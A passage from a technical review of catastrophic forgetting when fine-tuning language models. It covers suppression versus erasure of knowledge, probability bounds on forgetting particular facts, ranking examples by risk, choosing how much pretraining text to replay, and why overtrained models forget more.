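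Palit and colleagues found that much of the suppression in a pretrained model lay in a single direction of each weight matrix's change. When they fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on new facts, its recall of facts it already knew collapsed. Removing the largest component of each matrix's change restored most of the old facts, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect. Removing the largest component also made the model forget some new facts. But once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited version did at the same accuracy on new facts.

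Without this edit, whether the old facts recovered depended on the new data. When the new facts paired invented people with random answers, the old facts returned as training continued. When the new facts paired real products with their manufacturers, the old facts stayed hidden. Palit and colleagues suggest that the shared shift remained useful in the second case because a product's type gives a clue to its manufacturer, which would explain why training did not reverse the shift.

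Longer training can erode what the model has stored. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained transformers on an artificial language with known grammar rules, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of the rules. The models soon stopped using the omitted rules in their own output but could still interpret them in text they were given. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

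The learning rate affected the two stages differently. The time until a model stopped using the deleted rules was inversely proportional to the learning rate, as expected if the gradient steadily pushes the parameters in one direction. The time until it could no longer interpret those rules was inversely proportional to the *square* of the learning rate, which fits a random drift caused by noise in the updates. Random steps of size η move the parameters about η√t in t updates, so the number of updates needed to cover a fixed distance is proportional to 1/η². Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the time to suppression but quadruples the time to erosion. Pulling the parameters toward their pretrained values delayed or prevented the erosion.

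The topic training in Ruscio and colleagues' experiments lasted only 128 updates, so suppression is the more likely explanation for most of the damage. Their data don't show whether the fall in restricted accuracy reflects lost knowledge or merely a shift in favour of one sentiment label. A recovery test like Zheng and colleagues' would help distinguish the two.

Some forgetting must involve erasure, because a model can store only so much. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026) nearly eliminated forgetting by having models generate their own replay data, except in models that pretraining had filled nearly to capacity. Those models could not store new information without overwriting old information.

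## Predicting before training which facts a model will forget

A gradient measured just before an update predicts most of that update's damage, but protecting particular facts requires a forecast for the whole training run, made before it starts. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tried to calculate an upper limit on the probability that a run makes a model forget a given fact. They built a linear model that predicts the effects of small parameter changes very accurately, but five forecasts of forgetting based on it failed. A calculation that covers only some of the facts has held up so far.

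### Protected facts and their margins

Su and Zhang fine-tuned models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with rank-8 LoRAs. In most experiments, a model first learned 320 associations, each linking an invented entity to one of four labels. The researchers chose 64 of these as the protected facts, then trained the model on 128 new associations, usually for 40 updates. In other experiments, the protected facts were 64 true facts that the pretrained model already knew, and the new data were 256 false statements about other subjects.

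The *margin* of a fact is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the most probable wrong answer. If the right answer has a probability of 0.6 and the most probable wrong answer 0.2, the margin is ln 3, or about 1.1. A negative margin means the model answers wrongly. Su and Zhang checked the margins every ten updates and counted a fact as forgotten if its margin was negative at any check.

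They first trained the model once with a fixed order of batches, the *reference run*, and then usually did 32 test runs from the same starting parameters with other orders. They excluded any fact that the model forgot in the reference run, which removes the facts it would forget under any order. The forecasts therefore concern how far a different batch order can move a fact's margin from its path in the reference run.

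### A linear model from small perturbations

To build the linear model, Su and Zhang chose eight perpendicular directions in parameter space to which the margins of 16 protected facts were especially sensitive. At some point in the reference run, they shifted the parameters by 0.02 along one direction, continued training on the same batches and recorded the later margins. They then repeated this with the opposite shift. The difference between a fact's two margins, divided by 0.04, is the *response coefficient*. A coefficient of 0.5 means that a shift of 0.02 should change the margin by 0.01. For a shift along several directions, the linear model adds the effects of each.

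A response coefficient depends on more than the margin's slope, because a shift also changes every later gradient. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, each update multiplies a small shift by about 1 − ηh along a direction where the new task's loss has curvature h. Both this effect and changes in the margin's slope can therefore change the coefficients during a run.

Predicted and measured margin changes correlated at 0.974–0.998 on new combinations of the eight directions, in 15 runs on six models. Three runs at higher learning rates gave correlations of 0.939–0.995. The correlation was 0.057 with random directions, because the margin changes were smaller than the numerical noise in the model's calculations.

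### Why accurate local predictions failed

Su and Zhang preregistered five forecasts, writing down a success criterion for each before testing it on new data. All five missed.

| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| The linear model with Gaussian noise gives each fact's probability of being forgotten, with an average error below 0.05 | The average error was 0.060, all from false alarms |
| Changing the direction of added noise changes the forgetting rate by up to 14.5 percentage points | The rate changed by 3.2 points (95% interval −4.3 to 10.5) |
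| The drift of the response coefficients ranks facts by prediction error | The rank correlation fell from 0.639 to 0.075 on 128 new facts |
| Models with the same margins have the same range of possible futures | A statistical test rejected this (p = 0.00035) |
| Two directions in parameter space predict how runs diverge | They predicted how much runs diverged but not in which direction |

The Gaussian forecast was slightly off. The failure of the forecast about equal margins is more informative because it implies that the parameters contain information about future forgetting that the current margins don't. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) also derives a forgetting probability by comparing a fact's initial margin with an approximately Gaussian shift, and presents the result as a heuristic.

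Su and Zhang attribute the failures to how far the parameters move. In Qwen3-0.6B, they had checked the linear model for shifts of up to 0.08, where its relative error was already 37%. The median margin was 0.71 and a typical response was 0.50 per unit of shift, so forgetting a fact takes a shift of about 1.4, roughly 18 times the largest one checked. Random differences between batches alone move the parameters by about 0.77 in 40 updates, so every run leaves the region where the linear model was checked.

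Local measurements can't determine what happens beyond that region. Su and Zhang proved that two systems can have the same values, derivatives and noise within the region but very different probabilities of forgetting. The figure of 1.4 is a linear extrapolation, so the real distance may be shorter or longer. Linear forecasts have a firmer basis when a penalty pulls the parameters back toward the base model during fine-tuning. For this case, *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) proves a limit on the gap between the fine-tuned model and its linear approximation.

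### A bound on the probability of forgetting

Su and Zhang then asked a narrower question: how likely is it that random differences between batches push a margin down to a boundary of 0.01, just above zero? In the linear model, each update gives the margin a random push that averages zero. The fact is probably safe if its margin starts far from the boundary compared with the likely sum of the pushes. Freedman's inequality, a 1975 result about such sums, gives

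probability of forgetting ≤ exp(−(a − R)² / (2[V + c(a − R)/3]))

- **a** is the distance from the boundary to the fact's lowest margin in the reference run.
- **R** measures how much the response coefficients change during the run, expressed as the largest error in the margin that this change could cause.
- **V** is the estimated variance of the summed pushes, doubled for safety.
- **c** is the largest push that one update can give. It has a limit because training shortens any gradient longer than 1 (*gradient clipping*).

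The formula applies only if R is smaller than a. With invented values of a = 0.7, V = 0.001 and c = 0.1, the bound is 0.004% if R is zero, 0.4% if R is 0.3, and 7% if R is 0.5. Su and Zhang *certify* a fact if its bound is below 5%, so they would certify this fact only in the first two cases.

The proof covers the margin in the linear model, so whether the bound holds for the real margin has to be tested empirically. One of the proof's assumptions often fails. Among facts with R below a, 59% had margins that varied more between test runs than the doubled variance allows. The bound still held, probably because nearly all the certified facts were far from the boundary.

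### Where the bound failed

Su and Zhang tested the bound in 112 conditions, each a combination of model, data, learning rate and random seed. A simplified version that sets R to zero certified 81% of the eligible facts. It failed in 14 conditions, where the model forgot 34 certified facts significantly more often than the bound allowed. R was at least as large as a for all 34 of these facts.

The complete bound certified only 24% of the eligible facts, but it held in every condition. Across 34,256 combinations of a certified fact and a test run, the model never forgot the fact, although the bounds allowed about 131 cases of forgetting. These pooled counts are stronger evidence than the tests within each condition, because a fact with a bound of 5% failed its test only if the model forgot it in at least 8 of 32 runs. A fact with a true risk of 20% would usually have passed.

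Setting R to zero was only part of the problem, because a version of the bound with the correct coefficients at each time still failed on 14 facts, all with R at least as large as a. On the 34 facts where the simplified bound failed, the final margin varied between test runs by a median of 14.6 times the predicted amount, compared with 1.6 times on facts with R below a. A large R therefore seems to be a sign that a linear model fitted to one run won't describe the others. It is a conservative sign, since most facts with R above a survived every test run.

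Su and Zhang noticed the pattern after seeing the results of 41 earlier conditions, which contained 7 of the 14 failures. Their main preregistered test instead evaluated a rule that used the simplified bound only in conditions where the typical certified margin was large compared with its predicted variation. This rule would have removed every earlier failure, but on new starting parameters it failed in 5 of 31 conditions, one more than the criterion allowed.

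After looking at 15 of the new conditions, the researchers preregistered a test of the complete bound on later conditions, and then a second test on another 24. The complete bound held in all 43 conditions of the two tests. There is much less evidence about where the simplified bound fails, because it failed on only three facts in those conditions. All three had R at least as large as a, but so did about 62% of the facts that the simplified bound certified across the whole project. If failures were random among certified facts, all three would fit this pattern about a quarter of the time. The second test needed at least five failures of the simplified bound to decide whether the pattern was real, and it found one.

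The calculation also takes as much compute as about 38 test runs for 40 updates, or 68 for 80 updates. Repeating the fine-tuning 59 times without the model forgetting a fact would put an upper limit of 5% on the probability of forgetting it, with 95% confidence, so repetition takes less compute for longer runs. Neither approach makes much sense for a single run, which one can just carry out and test. The results don't carry over to other starting parameters either. With identical settings, the number of forgetting events in Qwen3-0.6B ranged from 0 to 233 depending on the seed.

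### Plain gradient descent instead of Adam

Su and Zhang used plain gradient descent for the new task, but most language-model fine-tuning uses Adam or its variant AdamW. With plain gradient descent, doubling a perturbation roughly doubled its effect throughout the run. With Adam, this proportionality broke down after about ten updates, so the linear model fails before the end of even a 40-update run.

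The bound would also need a new derivation for Adam. Adam rescales gradients after clipping, so clipping no longer limits each gradient's effect in the same way, and momentum carries that effect into later updates. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, point out that Adam's separate step sizes for each parameter can change the sign of a linear forecast. Suppose training on a new example would help an old answer by 3 through one parameter and harm it by 2 through another. If Adam doubles the second step relative to the first, the total changes from +1 to −1.

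The amount of forgetting can also depend on the optimizer. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) found that GPT-2 models forgot significantly more with plain gradient descent than with their pretraining optimizer, at the same performance on the new task. We can therefore infer little about the risks in an ordinary Adam run from the risks measured in Su and Zhang's experiments.

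### Ranking examples by risk

Choosing old examples for replay requires only a good guess at which are most at risk, not a probability for each one. In *What Will My Model Forget?*, Jin and Ren (2024) predicted which examples models would forget when fine-tuned to correct a single wrong answer. In one case, correcting FLAN-T5's answer to a question about public relations made it wrongly judge that two questions about losing weight were not duplicates. The correction sharply lowered the scores of the words "not" and "duplicates", and a small part of that change carried over to the old example. This reversed the old example's answer because its margin had been only 0.07.

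The table shows how well three methods identified the examples that FLAN-T5-Large forgot. The F1 score combines the share of flagged examples that the model forgot with the share of forgotten examples that the method flagged. A perfect score is 100.

| Forecast based on | Only output layer trained | LoRA | All parameters trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often earlier corrections made the model forget the example | 60.0 | 43.9 | 48.4 |
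| Linear approximation | 68.4 | 19.5 | 12.7 |
| Learned similarity between examples | 67.8 | 48.7 | 51.5 |

The linear forecast's failure is weaker evidence against linear models than it seems, because Jin and Ren used only the output layer's gradients to reduce computation. This calculation is exact when only that layer is trained, but otherwise it omits most of the trained parameters. A linear model that included all of them might have done better.

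Even imperfect rankings can help in choosing which old examples to replay. When FLAN-T5-3B was fine-tuned with LoRA to correct a series of errors, its accuracy on old examples fell by 4.4% without replay, 1.9% with random replay, and 0.14% with replay of the examples that the learned-similarity method predicted it would forget.

In *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (Jin and Ren, 2024), the same researchers predicted forgetting from its pattern across other tasks, much as a shop recommends products based on other customers' purchases. They fine-tuned models on many tasks separately and recorded in a table how much each task damaged each old example. For a new task, they measured the damage to 30 old examples and used the table to estimate the rest. On OLMo-7B-Instruct, this gave an F1 score of 58.2, compared with 6.4 for random guessing. The 30 measurements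 require a complete or partial fine-tuning run, so this method doesn't strictly predict forgetting before training either.

Much of the pattern of forgetting was simple. A method that only added an overall effect for each task to an overall effect for each example scored 55.8, which suggests that some examples are easily forgotten whatever the model learns next. The patterns were less simple in newer model families.

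Gradients barely predicted forgetting in Jin and Ren's study. On OLMo-1B, the inner product of an old example's gradient with the actual weight change had a correlation of −0.003 with forgetting. This inner product is the slope term of the second-order expansion for the whole run. The result seems to conflict with that of Yang and colleagues, whose models mostly forgot the questions with the most strongly opposed gradients. But Yang and colleagues compared the extremes among opposed questions and counted changed answers, while Jin and Ren correlated changes in loss across all examples. Gradients may identify the answers most likely to be forgotten without ranking the rest.

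Ren and colleagues' distinction between *collision* and *erosion* could explain why. In collision, a few updates strongly oppose an old answer, while in erosion, many weakly opposing updates add up. For example, erosion occurs when training on worked mathematics solutions gradually makes a model less likely to answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter. Skipping the training tokens that conflicted most with the model's predictions reduced collision but hardly affected erosion. Gradients at the start of training should reveal collision more easily than erosion, because erosion depends on small effects that keep pointing the same way.

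The base model's loss on an example can help predict forgetting before any fine-tuning on the new task. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that OLMo-2-7B, when trained on chemistry text, forgot less about instruction examples on which its base model already had a low loss. Among examples on which the instruction-tuned model did equally well, those familiar to the base model were forgotten about a quarter as much as the others. In Su and Zhang's setting, a simple measure, the fact's distance to the boundary in the reference run, ranked the risk of forgetting better than the simplified probability bound did in five of six earlier conditions.

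## Mixing pretraining text into mathematics training

Most training runs replay a random sample of the old domain's data, often text the model hasn't seen before, rather than ranking old examples by risk. The main decision is how much to include. Including more reduces forgetting but leaves less training for the new domain. Kalra and colleagues tried to choose the amount by measuring the loss landscape before training on the mixture. They used OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, with general web text as the old domain and mathematics as the new one.

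### The longest step the old domain tolerates

The *relative critical learning rate* is the smallest learning rate at which an update computed from one loss raises another loss. The *relative critical sharpness* is 2 divided by that learning rate, so a higher sharpness means that the learning rate must be smaller to avoid raising the other loss.

For a plain gradient step with learning rate η, the second-order expansion gives the change in the old loss as approximately

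−η g·n + ½η² nᵀHn

where g and H are the old loss's gradient and Hessian, and n is the gradient of the loss used for training. If g·n and nᵀHn are both positive, setting this change to zero gives

relative critical learning rate = 2 g·n / nᵀHn

relative critical sharpness = nᵀHn / g·n

Suppose g·n is 0.2 and nᵀHn is 40. The critical learning rate is then 0.01 and the sharpness is 200. At a learning rate of 0.005, the slope term is −0.001 and the curvature term is +0.0005, so the old loss falls by 0.0005. At 0.02, the terms are −0.004 and +0.008, so the old loss rises by 0.004.

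Relative critical sharpness depends on slope as well as curvature. Halving g·n to 0.1 doubles the sharpness to 400, even though the Hessian hasn't changed. If the gradients conflict, even a tiny step raises the old loss, so the critical learning rate is zero. It is also zero at an exact minimum of the old loss where the loss curves upward along the update, because g is zero there. High sharpness can therefore mean strong curvature, poor gradient alignment, or that pretraining has nearly converged.

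### Finding the threshold with forward passes

The formula requires second derivatives, but one can also find the threshold by trying different step lengths. Each trial takes one *forward pass*, which computes the loss on a batch without computing gradients. The search has two phases:

1. Start from a guess and keep doubling the learning rate until the old loss exceeds its original value. If the guess is already too high, keep halving it until the loss falls below that value.
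2. Test the midpoint of the resulting interval, keep the half that contains the threshold, and repeat until the ends differ by less than a sixteenth.

In the example above, a search starting at 0.006 finds a lower loss there and a higher one at 0.012. It then tries 0.009, 0.0105, 0.00975 and 0.010125, and returns about 0.0099 after six forward passes. Later searches start from the previous estimate, so five or six passes are usually enough. Finding the Hessian's largest eigenvalue can take hundreds of iterations, each requiring second derivatives.

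The search evaluates the actual loss, so it doesn't assume constant curvature along the step. After a large training instability, the landscape may change so much that the previous estimate is far off and the first phase needs many more trials. Kalra and colleagues therefore limit that phase to 40 iterations.

### Web text and mathematics in OLMo-2

Kalra and colleagues started from the last checkpoint of OLMo-2's main pretraining stage, which had used 4 trillion tokens. Without changing the model's parameters, they computed updates from mixtures of web text and mathematics and measured how large each update could be before it raised the loss on several kinds of data.

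When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the relative critical sharpness for web text was about ten times that for the other data, so the highest safe learning rate for web text was about a tenth of theirs. Adding web text to the mixture lowered this sharpness. When the mixture was almost entirely web text, the sharpness rose for mathematics and for questions from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and MMLU (general knowledge). The curves crossed at a web-text share of about 0.7, and this mixture allowed the highest learning rate before any of the losses rose.

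A simple example produces the same pattern. Suppose the gradients for web text and mathematics are perpendicular and both have length 1. In the plane of these two gradients, let the web-text loss have a curvature of 70 in every direction and the mathematics loss a curvature of 30. For a mixture with a share p of web text, the training gradient is p times the web-text gradient plus 1 − p times the mathematics gradient. The formula then gives these critical learning rates:

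| Share of web text | Limit for web text | Limit for mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003 | 0.073 |
| 50% | 0.029 | 0.067 |
| 70% | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| 90% | 0.031 | 0.008 |

The crossing is at 70% because of the invented curvatures, but the general shape doesn't depend on them. Adding web text raises its own limit because its gradient becomes a larger part of the update. Kalra and colleagues suggest that the falling sharpness means the domains' landscapes align. In this example, however, the sharpness falls even though the domains' gradients stay perpendicular and neither landscape changes.

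To test the prediction, the team trained the model on different mixtures at several constant learning rates. Each run lasted 16,000 steps, or about 1 billion tokens. GSM8K accuracy was usually highest with little web text and a learning rate above the limit for web text. MMLU accuracy was higher below that limit. The best compromise was 60% web text, close to the predicted 70%, at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵.

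That result is encouraging, but it comes from one comparison on one model, and the best compromise depends on how much weight each benchmark is given. Someone interested only in mathematics would use far less web text. Accuracy on GSM8K also rises unusually fast with training, which is partly why the researchers chose it. During OLMo-2's original *mid-training*, a late stage of pretraining on selected data, GSM8K accuracy jumped from 25% to 58% at a single checkpoint. Other skills might need longer runs and a different mixture.

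For the full mid-training mixture, which also includes encyclopedia articles, academic papers and instruction data, the same measurement suggests about 60% web text, compared with the 47% that OLMo-2's developers used. Kalra and colleagues did not train a model to test which proportion is better.

### From one step to a whole run

The measurement covers a single update, but the test runs had 16,000, and the threshold can change over a run of that length. Kalra and colleagues measured critical sharpness on OLMo-2's published checkpoints, using the same loss for the update and the measurement. Critical sharpness fell early in pretraining, then rose through the rest of pretraining and mid-training. A learning rate that is safe at the start may therefore be too high later.

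A temporary rise in loss can also be worth accepting. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) saw the training loss jump during the first few steps of fine-tuning, especially at high learning rates. The loss later fell below its starting value, and the higher learning rates gave a better final loss. Rejecting every step that raised the loss would have excluded those learning rates.

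*Stepping on the Edge* (Roulet, Agarwala and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem with methods that choose each learning rate to reduce the loss at the next step. When every update used the whole dataset, these methods eventually did worse than a well-tuned constant learning rate. Their short steps let sharpness keep growing, which forced even shorter steps, until the learning rate had fallen about a thousandfold. With a constant learning rate, overshooting in the sharpest direction kept the sharpness from growing further. These experiments are only indirect evidence about forgetting in language models, because they followed a single loss and the effect is weaker with small batches.

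A single expansion covering the whole run tends to overestimate the pretraining loss. When Watts and colleagues fine-tuned models on code, the predicted loss was usually too high, and the error grew with the fine-tuning learning rate. Predictions based on the curvature at the start could therefore overstate how much the model will forget at a high learning rate.

The order of the data matters too. According to Kotha and Liang, methods that repeatedly adjust a mixture for immediate benefit tend to use the most relevant data first, although it is often more useful near the end. A one-step measurement doesn't account for this, so it is probably most useful for choosing a few mixtures to compare in short training runs.

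### When pretraining text undoes fine-tuning

A model can also forget in the other direction, losing fine-tuned behaviour when it is later trained on pretraining text. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* (2026) studies this case in Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model. The researchers varied the share of fine-tuning data in the fine-tuning mixture, calling this share the *concentration*. They then trained the models on pretraining data and split each step's effect on the fine-tuning loss into a slope term and a curvature term.

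As training became more concentrated, the curvature term mattered more, and the fine-tuning loss curved more sharply along the updates that undid the behaviour. This made the behaviour easier to erase, even when the gradients of the two domains did not conflict. For example, if the gradients are perpendicular and the learning rate is 0.01, one step raises the fine-tuning loss by 0.0005 when the curvature term nᵀHn is 10, and by 0.002 when it is 40.

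Ruscio and colleagues had found that the slope accounted for most large increases in old-task loss within single updates. The two results are compatible, because the curvature term can become more important while remaining smaller than the slope term. Both studies expand the loss again at every step, so they may understate the effect of curvature over a whole run. It is unknown whether the effect is as strong in much larger models.

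Mixing pretraining text into fine-tuning can thus preserve general knowledge and also protect the new behaviour from later training. Adding the new domain's data to pretraining has a similar benefit. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, a model that saw this data during pretraining retained it better through later fine-tuning, even when its loss on the data was no lower immediately after learning.

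### When 1% is enough

Other experiments found that far less replay could prevent most forgetting. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 domains, with 0.3 to 30 million distinct tokens from each. Pretraining text made up between 0% and 5% of the mixture. They fitted the results with a *scaling law*, a formula that predicts loss from quantities such as model size and the amount of data:

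loss after = loss before + A Dᵝ / ((1 + Bp)N)ᵅ + E

Both losses are on pretraining text. D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, N the number of parameters, and p the share of pretraining text. The other symbols are constants fitted separately for each domain. In the formula, replay has the same effect as multiplying N by 1 + Bp. For mathematics, B is 9,135, so 1% replay is equivalent to making the model about 92 times as large. For Wikipedia, which is more like the pretraining text, B is 287 and the factor is only 3.9.

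The fitted constants give the following approximate increases in pretraining loss after fine-tuning on 30 million distinct tokens:

| New domain | Model size | No replay | 1% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 41 million | 1.82 | 0.12 |
| Mathematics | 1.27 billion | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Wikipedia | 41 million | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Wikipedia | 1.27 billion | 0.07 | 0.06 |

Replay helps most when a small model learns a very different domain, but it can't remove the constant E, which is 0.05 or 0.06 in nearly every domain. Bethune and colleagues attribute E to the fine-tuning learning rate, which is higher than the rate at the end of pretraining and undoes some of the benefit of having lowered it. Even fine-tuning on pretraining text alone could therefore raise the loss slightly.

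The formula's average error was 0.49% of the total loss, or about 0.015 for a loss of 3. That is small compared with the damage to a small model without replay, but it is a quarter the size of a 0.06 increase in loss. When the researchers fitted the formula to models of up to 334 million parameters and at most 3 million tokens, it predicted the losses of larger runs with an average error of 0.83%.

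Replay can use very little pretraining text. In one run with 1% replay, the new-domain validation loss reached its minimum after about 1,800 steps, when the model had seen only about 600,000 tokens of pretraining text. But in a longer run, repeating a small sample too often made the model overfit to it, and the loss on other pretraining text rose.

### Why the recommended shares differ

Bethune and colleagues used conditions in which forgetting was easier to prevent. Their learning rate was one-thirtieth of the pretraining peak, and they evaluated each model at its lowest validation loss on the new domain. Kalra and colleagues trained for 16,000 steps on many more distinct tokens. They also wanted the best balance between two benchmarks, which may require more replay than preventing most of the rise in pretraining loss.

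A small share of old data can also protect a model over a whole run even if it barely affects the first step. Suppose the old loss is ½ × 100x², the new loss is ½(x − 1)², and training starts at x = 0. The old gradient is zero at that point, so adding 1% replay hardly changes the first update. The old gradient grows with x, and training on the mixture eventually stops at about x = 0.5 instead of x = 1. This reduces the final old loss from 50 to about 12, preventing about three-quarters of the damage.

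If the old loss had a curvature of 1,000 along a direction, 1% replay would prevent more than 99% of the damage but also block most of the learning along that direction. Replay has the most effect where the old loss curves most sharply, and the model can still learn the new domain along flatter directions. The relative critical learning rate at x = 0 would not reflect this protection, because it is zero for any mixture that contains some new data.

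Longer training on large new datasets may call for more replay. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models of 99 million to 6 billion parameters on English, French and German in turn, using 100 billion tokens per language. For the 560-million-parameter model, the final validation loss over all three languages was about 3.3 without replay and 3.0 with 50% replay. The loss with 25% replay was between the two.

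If the amount of new data stays the same, 25% replay requires 1.33 times as much computation as training without replay, and 50% requires twice as much. The researchers found that 25% replay was a better use of computation than a larger model, but that raising replay from 25% to 50% was not.

They also tried a method intended to align the gradients of old and new data without gradient surgery. Every 500 batches, it kept only a tenth of the parameter change made over those batches. Combined with 25% replay, this raised the 560-million-parameter model's average benchmark score from 66.4 to 67.5. The method also reduces how far the parameters move, so the improvement may not come from better gradient alignment.

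### Replay can help the new domain too

Kotha and Liang found that replay, which mixes old data into training on a new domain, sped up learning of the new domain when new data were scarce. They trained 150-million-parameter models on 4 billion tokens in total, with only 4 million distinct tokens from the new domain, which they repeated many times. When they added replay to the final stage, they shortened the earlier stage of general training to keep the total number of steps the same.

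The table shows the gain in data efficiency from the best replay share. A value of 1.5 means that training without replay would need 1.5 times as much new-domain data to reach the same loss.

| New domain | Fine-tuning | Mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.49 | 1.85 |
| Code | 1.09 | 1.53 |
| Instruction following | 1.87 | 2.06 |

Fine-tuning restarted the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule, while mid-training kept both. Replay also reduced the loss on general text. On Llama 3.1 8B, replay improved accuracy by up to 4.5% on web navigation and 2% on questions in Basque.

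Kotha and Liang suggest that replay may soften the initial jump in loss or reduce overfitting. They illustrate overfitting with a linear regression in 400 dimensions. When there were fewer new examples than dimensions, the model fitted the noise in those examples, and adding old examples reduced the error. A well-tuned penalty on large weight changes reduced it even more. But in the language models, a penalty on large weights helped little, so the regression explains only part of the benefit of replay.

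The gain also depended on what the model had seen earlier. When 75% of the new-domain data were already in the first training stage, more replay no longer helped and sometimes hurt. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) found that replay later in training was no substitute for including the domain in pretraining, which still improved results at every replay setting tested.

### Replaying predictions instead of text

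Replay usually trains the model to predict the next token of old text. Marek and colleagues also tested a version that penalises changes in the model's whole distribution over next tokens, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For small parameter changes, this penalty resembles elastic weight consolidation without the diagonal approximation. It also remains meaningful for large changes, because training keeps comparing the current model's actual predictions with the original model's.

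Marek and colleagues did not have the original pretraining data when they taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a hardware description language, so they replayed text from another model's training data. Replaying it with the ordinary next-token loss caused more forgetting than no replay, perhaps because the model also had to learn the unfamiliar text. Penalising changes in the model's predictions on the same text almost eliminated forgetting. The penalty worked equally well on text the model generated itself, so neither the original data nor a close substitute was necessary.

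Replay also let models with 6 million parameters reach a given new-domain loss quickly at a high learning rate without much forgetting. Without replay, lowering the fine-tuning learning rate reduced forgetting, but the benefit levelled off while the number of steps needed to reach the same loss kept growing.

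## Why longer pretraining makes a model forget more

How much a model forgets depends on the base model as well as on the fine-tuning data. Longer pretraining lowers the loss on general text, but it doesn't always give a better starting point for fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found cases where extra pretraining improved the base model but made the fine-tuned model worse, which they call *catastrophic overtraining*.

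### The effect in OLMo-1B

The clearest case was OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Springer and colleagues took six checkpoints, saved after 40 billion to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, and fine-tuned each on chatbot responses that people had preferred. For each checkpoint, they tried learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁴ and kept the rate that gave the best instruction following.

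Before fine-tuning, benchmark scores kept rising with more pretraining. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on instruction following than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on science questions. The 3-trillion-token checkpoint was no better than the one pretrained on 1.5 trillion. When the model was instead fine-tuned to answer questions about images, its image-task scores kept improving with more pretraining, but some of its text skills got worse.

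The same tests showed no such effect in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. This may be because those models had far fewer training tokens per parameter. OLMo-1B began to get worse at around 2,500 tokens per parameter, and a 7-billion-parameter model would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach that ratio.

The OLMo-1B checkpoints also came from a single pretraining run in which the learning rate fell over time. Later checkpoints had therefore seen more tokens and trained at a lower learning rate, and either difference could explain the result.

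### Controlled experiments on small models

To remove this confound, Springer and colleagues pretrained separate models of 15, 30 and 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, lowering each model's learning rate to zero by the end of its run.

They first added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did steadily more damage to the web-text predictions as pretraining got longer. Early in pretraining, the base model improved faster than the damage grew, so the noisy model also improved. Later, the damage grew faster, and the noisy model got worse. With more noise, the noisy model started getting worse earlier in pretraining.

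Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. The distance the parameters moved was roughly proportional to the learning rate and hardly depended on the length of pretraining. Models pretrained for longer moved about as far but forgot more, so their old-domain loss rose more steeply with distance.

Longer pretraining eventually worsened web-text predictions after fine-tuning on mathematics, code and two of the classification tasks, even when the learning rate was chosen separately for each base model, as it would be in practice. For two classification tasks, longer pretraining also worsened performance on the task itself. A lower learning rate could delay the damage to web-text predictions, but the model then learned less of the new task.

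The second-order expansion explains only part of this sensitivity. It predicted the effect of very small changes well, but it substantially underestimated the loss after larger changes, both for noise and for fine-tuning on news classification. Watts and colleagues' predictions for code, however, were usually too high.

### A model in which every new feature adds sensitivity

Springer and colleagues also give a mathematical example in which longer training inevitably makes a model more fragile. In it, a network with two linear layers learns to reproduce a matrix. Starting from small weights, the network learns the matrix's singular values one at a time, largest first. We can think of each singular value σ as the strength of a feature.

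Learning a feature lowers the loss by σ². It also requires larger weights in both layers, and the weights in each layer amplify any noise in the other. If each layer has d rows and columns and every weight receives noise of variance γ², this amplification adds 2dγ²σ to the expected loss. Learning the feature therefore raises the expected loss after noise if σ is less than 2dγ².

Suppose the features have strengths 2, 1, 0.4 and 0.1, and 2dγ² is 0.5. Leaving out a small constant that is the same in every row, the losses are:

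| Features learned | Loss without noise | Loss with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.17 | 5.17 |
| 1 | 1.17 | 2.17 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.71 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.75 |

Fine-tuning can have a similar effect. If a feature has strength 1 after pretraining and the new task needs strength 3, learning the feature lowered the pretraining loss by 1, but fine-tuning then raises it by 4. A feature that the network never learned stays at zero during fine-tuning, so it doesn't raise the pretraining loss. A penalty on moving away from the base model can stop the learned feature halfway, at strength 2. The pretraining loss then rises by only 1, but the network fits the new task less well.

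The learning rate plays no part in this account, because the extra features alone make the network more sensitive.

### The edge of stability

The other explanation starts from a limit on how sharp a loss surface can become during training. On the loss ½ax², which has curvature a, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηa, where η is the learning rate. With a curvature of 20 and a learning rate of 0.09, the factor is −0.8, so the parameter jumps back and forth across the minimum but gets closer. If the learning rate is 0.11 instead, the factor is −1.2 and each jump is larger than the last. The jumps grow whenever the curvature is greater than 2/η.

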